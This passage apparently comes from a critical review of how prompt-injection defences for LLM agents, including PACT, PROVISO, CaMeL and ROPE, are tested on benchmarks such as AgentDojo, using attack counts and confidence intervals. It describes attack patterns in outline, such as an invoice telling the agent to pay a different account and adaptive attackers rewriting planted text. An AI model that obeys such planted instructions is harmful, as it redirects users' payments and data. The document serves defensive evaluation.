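| **Correct labels** | Tests the rule and its code | Adds the errors in the contracts |
| **Inferred labels** | Adds the errors in the labels | Tests the system as deployed |

Fan and colleagues tested PACT with everything correct in controlled scenarios and with everything inferred on AgentDojo. They also introduced role errors into correct contracts, but they didn't run AgentDojo with correct labels. The loss of utility on AgentDojo could therefore come from wrong labels, wrong roles or the rule itself, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

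Rules learned from the test attacks inflate a score more directly. If a benchmark's attacker always uses the same account, a rule that blocks that account will stop every attack in the benchmark but no attack that uses a different account. ContrAgent's lowest attack success rate has this weakness because its developers measured it on the same attacks ContrAgent had learned from. To measure protection against new attacks, the tester first has to divide the attacks into one set for learning rules and another for testing, keeping all versions of an attacker's goal in the same set.

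### Attacks written after the contracts

Even hand-written contracts can fit the test too closely if the people who wrote them have seen the attacks. The remedy is to freeze the contracts, record their hashes, and then have other people write new attacks. Fan and colleagues did part of this by generating 30 attacks after freezing PACT's contracts. The monitor handled all 30 correctly. They don't say that anyone outside the team wrote the attacks.

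A stronger test lets the attacker learn from failed attempts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated this by using a language model to guess the type of defence from the success counts of earlier attempts and then rewrite the planted text. PIGuard, a classifier that detects planted instructions, stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

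The ROPE paper tested several defences with AutoDojo, which changes the text of an attack but keeps the attacker's goal fixed. On Qwen3-235B, attack success against DRIFT rose from 7.1% to 28.5%, while ROPE's results barely changed. ROPE's stability makes sense because it checks where a value occurs and ignores the wording around it. But AutoDojo doesn't look for a different goal that the rules permit. A test of argument contracts should also let the attacker choose new goals, such as getting the agent to pay a registered supplier twice or pick the wrong one of two approved recipients.

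The tester should also attack the version that people will use. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for a monitor that keeps every block needed to separate outside influence from a harmful action. All their experiments used a version that can restore some blocked calls and make repairs without checking the final call again. The proof doesn't cover that version, though it may work well. Their adaptive attacker failed against all 30 targets outside the user's authority.

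### How many attacks are enough

Thirty failures out of 30 sounds conclusive, but an attack that works one time in fifty would produce the same result more than half the time. A Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with a result. For an observed share p̂ in n independent trials, the interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the monitor blocks every attack, p̂ is 1 and the lower end simplifies to

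n / (n + 3.84).

| Attacks, all blocked | Lower bound on the share blocked |
|---|---|
| 13 | 77.2% |
| 27 | 87.5% |
| 30 | 88.6% |
| 100 | 96.3% |
| 381 | 99.0% |

A claim that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed therefore needs about 381 attacks without a success. The bounds account for the small number of tests, but they assume that the attacks are independent and resemble the ones the system will face. Ten wordings of one attack provide much less information than ten different attacks, and a real attacker will repeat whatever works.

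### PACT's controlled scenarios

Fan and colleagues' main test of PACT's rule supplies the correct labels and uses 17 scenarios involving email, messaging, files, code, API calls and calendars. They say each scenario contains both a harmless action and an attack, but the published error counts fit a total of nine harmless cases and eight attacks.

| Defence | Harmless cases allowed (of 9) | Attacks blocked (of 8) |
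|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| FIDES, re-implemented | 6 | 3 |
| CaMeL, re-implemented | 3 | 8 |
| PACT at level L2 | 9 | 8 |

The perfect score confirms that PACT's rule behaves as expected from the separation proof. The other rows are weak evidence about FIDES and CaMeL themselves because the re-implemented versions represent whole-call enforcement.

PACT also made no mistakes in 50 further scenarios and against 25 attacks written with full knowledge of the mechanism. Another set covered health care, online shopping, social media, server administration and smart homes, with contracts written independently of the scenarios. PACT allowed all 14 harmless cases and blocked all 11 attacks. The re-implemented versions of FIDES and CaMeL also blocked all 11 attacks, but FIDES allowed only five of the harmless cases and CaMeL only two. These results make it less likely that the rule works only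 on the original 17 scenarios. They don't show whether it would work on tools whose arguments have unclear roles, since the paper describes the roles in the five-domain set as clear.

### PACT on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo runs are a much better test of PACT as a working system, because PACT had to infer its labels and contracts. They used all 97 harmless tasks and 27 attacks. In the paper's results table, CaMeL and PACT stop every attack on all five models, so the table here lists attack resistance only for the undefended agent.

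| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, CaMeL | Utility, PACT | Attacks that failed with no defence (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 25 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 24 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 24 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the last three models, which they call the strongest. With these models, PACT completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the harmless tasks at 100% security, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. Their description is odd, because Qwen-plus completed more tasks without a defence than any of the three.

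The last column shows why the security result is weak evidence for PACT. The undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 attacks, and PACT improved the count by only one to three. With GPT-4o-mini, the 95% intervals overlap, running from 71.9% to 96.1% without a defence and from 87.5% to 100% with PACT. Comparing the same tasks directly is more accurate, and there three results changed, all in PACT's favour. If the monitor made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

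Across the five models, PACT stopped ten attacks that had succeeded without it. That looks less like chance, but the five runs reuse the same 27 tasks, so the ten successes aren't independent. For GPT-4o-mini alone, PACT blocked all three attacks that would otherwise have worked, and with so few attacks the lower confidence bound on the blocking rate is only 44%.

The attacks may have been weak. Three of the 27 attacks here succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, or 11%, while the ROPE paper measured an attack success rate of 49.6% for the same model on AgentDyn with no defence. The benchmarks differ, but the higher rate leaves far more successful attacks for a defence to prevent. With ROPE, the rate fell to 0.3%, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 46.7% to 36.7%. Even if PACT and ROPE are equally secure, this result is better evidence for ROPE than 27 out of 27 is for PACT.

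PACT's paper also reports inconsistent security figures for Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus. The text gives 96.3% for both, but the results table gives 100%. The difference is a single attack, but the test is so small that one attack is also PACT's entire gain on Qwen-max. An appendix mentions Wilson confidence intervals for the main results, but the paper doesn't print any.

The utility comparison is stronger because it uses 97 tasks and PACT beat CaMeL on every model. With GPT-4o-mini, PACT completed 45 tasks and CaMeL completed 30. With Qwen-max the gap was only eight tasks, so its size is uncertain. The results support the claim that PACT blocks harmless work less often than the version of CaMeL it was compared with. They don't show that the two are equally secure, because 27 attacks are too few to distinguish a monitor that lets through 1% of attacks from one that lets through 10%.

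### InjecAgent and the seven-day trial

InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, tested PACT on many more attacks. PACT blocked all 1,598 harmful calls, of which 510 would have caused direct harm and 1,088 would have stolen data. The re-implemented CaMeL also blocked them all, while the re-implemented FIDES blocked 68.1%. The sample is large enough to put the lower bound on PACT's block rate at 99.8%, but it includes no harmless calls, so a monitor that refused every call would have scored the same.

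In the seven-day trial, PACT monitored 280 calls to 15 tools, blocked all 13 observed attacks and allowed all 267 harmless calls. The lower bound on the share of attacks blocked is 77%. The upper bound on the share of harmless calls blocked is 1.4%, which is encouraging but applies only to the routine work in this trial.

The number of attacks is also uncertain. PACT blocked 13 calls, the same as the number of observed attacks. If the team recognised attacks partly by looking at what the monitor blocked, a successful attack could have gone unnoticed among the 267 calls counted as harmless. Fan and colleagues don't describe how they identified the attacks or who wrote them. A future trial could avoid this doubt by planting known attacks, hiding the list from the people who run the monitor, and having someone review a sample of the allowed calls.

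### PROVISO

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVISO*, a paper from October 2026, replace fixed contracts with a learned controller. It doesn't ask whether a proposed action is safe in isolation but compares the action with an alternative, which may be a refusal or another attempt at the task. It works in four steps:

1. It sorts the available text into trusted material (K), outside material (G), the proposed action (P₀) and the alternative (P₁). The user's request and the tool definitions belong to K.
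2. A text encoder turns each passage into a vector, and the controller adds a learned marker for its category. The same sentence therefore has a different representation when it comes from the user than when it comes from a web page.
3. A small network with 17.4 million parameters compares the four categories twice. It then estimates the value V(a) of each action a, based on past outcomes that people or programs scored for safety and usefulness.
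4. The controller chooses the action with the highest V(a) − τₐ, where τₐ is an adjustment that sets how readily it departs from the proposed action.

In the paper's main example, the user asks the agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C. The invoice may supply the amount but not the recipient. This is the rule in an argument contract, but PROVISO has to learn it from examples, so it is not guaranteed to apply the rule to a new case.

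Yan and colleagues ran each AgentDojo task twice with Gemma 4 31B, in separate copies of the simulated environment. One run used BIPIA, which marks outside text in the prompt and repeats the user's request. The other used DRIFT, which plans the task and removes instructions it detects in tool results. The controller then chose which completed run to carry out.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed (of 97) | Tasks completed under attack (of 2,516) | Successful attacks (of 2,516) |
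|---|---|---|---|
| PROVISO | 85 | 2,149 | 7 |
| SecAlign | 86 | 2,097 | 87 |
| BIPIA | 82 | 2,045 | 5 |
| DRIFT | 82 | 2,039 | 8 |

PROVISO's attack success rate of 0.28% is low, but BIPIA and DRIFT achieved about the same without it. PROVISO chose between two runs that were already defended, so it mainly helped by completing more tasks. It completed the user's task and avoided the attack in 2,147 cases, compared with 2,066 if it had always chosen the BIPIA run, a gain of 3.2 percentage points. The table has no undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many of the 2,516 attacks would have worked on Gemma without a defense.

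The AgentDojo test also provides little evidence about provenance. The category for outside material contained only a fixed sentence, and tool results entered the controller's memory as part of the run in which they were read. In a separate test on malicious add-ons for agents, removing the category markers changed the score by only 0.49 points, with an interval that included zero. The evidence is therefore stronger for choosing between two attempts than for labelling sources.

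Two other tests are closer to argument checks. On 707 proposed calls from the ToolSafe benchmark, PROVISO missed one of 340 unsafe calls and blocked five of 367 harmless ones. TS-Guard, the benchmark's own guard model, missed 33 unsafe calls and blocked 20 harmless ones. In a simulated payment task, the records the agent read contradicted the user's authorization in a quarter of cases. PROVISO made 88.5% of the payments correctly, and fewer than 0.4% of cases ended in an unsafe transfer.

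Yan and colleagues trained a separate controller for each benchmark, using other examples from that benchmark. On AgentDojo, they put all attacks on the same user task in either the training data or the test data. But AgentDojo combines each attacker's goal with many user tasks, so most of the goals in the test data had probably also appeared in training. They didn't test any controller on attacks adapted to PROVISO or on a benchmark it hadn't been trained on. A real payment system would also need a safe copy of its environment in which to try both runs, and its operator would have to pay for both.

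### Tests by other groups and on newer models

CaMeL has received the most outside testing. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests it against attacks that tamper with the user's task. The CaMeL policies, written for that paper, require recipients and amounts to come from trusted fields. Attack success stayed below 2%, but the agent completed only 13.3% of the harmless tasks. In the ROPE paper, CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks. Together with the earlier tests, these results suggest that low utility is a real problem for CaMeL, at least when outsiders write the policies.

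*INFUSE* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on which parts of a defence are re-implemented. The paper tested a "CaMeL-style" gate on commands, without CaMeL's interpreter or quarantined model, and an adapted version of the policy-based defence Progent. It used 200 cases for each combination of model and defence. In nine of ten comparisons, the defended agent's interval overlapped the undefended agent's. The paper is right to limit its conclusion to its own adaptations, because removing the interpreter removes CaMeL's main way of tracking values.

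*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a clearer benefit for Progent in a small re-test on AgentDojo. Over three repeats, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but utility also fell, from about 45% to 26%. An attack disguised as a policy did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The re-test used a small local model to write the policies, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o, so Progent might lose less utility with better policies.

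No one seems to have published an independent replication of PACT, IntentFlow or PROVISO, and few tests use recent models. *Beyond Instruction Override* ran some of its tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, but PACT's AgentDojo results come from older Qwen models and GPT-4o-mini, and ROPE's newest agent model is about as old. The monitor's rule doesn't depend on the model, so the same calls with the same labels should get the same decisions. But a newer model may rewrite values more often or choose different tools, and only live tests can show whether the labels remain accurate.

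### What a credible report must state

The table applies these requirements to PACT's paper.

| What to state | What PACT's paper provides |
|---|---|
| Numbers of attacks and harmless tasks, with intervals | Numbers, but no printed intervals |
| Results for the same tasks with no defence | Yes |
| The model's proposals and the monitor's decisions | Not separated on AgentDojo |
| Harmless calls blocked, as well as tasks completed | Blocked calls for the seven-day trial; only completed tasks for AgentDojo |
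| Who supplied the labels and roles | Yes |
| Who wrote the attacks, and whether they came after the contracts | 30 later attacks, authors not stated |
| Which versions and policies of rival defences the team ran | Re-implementations in the 17 scenarios; policies for AgentDojo not described |
| Exact models, including current ones | Five named models, none current |
| Latency per call, including label inference and waiting for the user | Only the final check, under 272 microseconds in 99% of cases |
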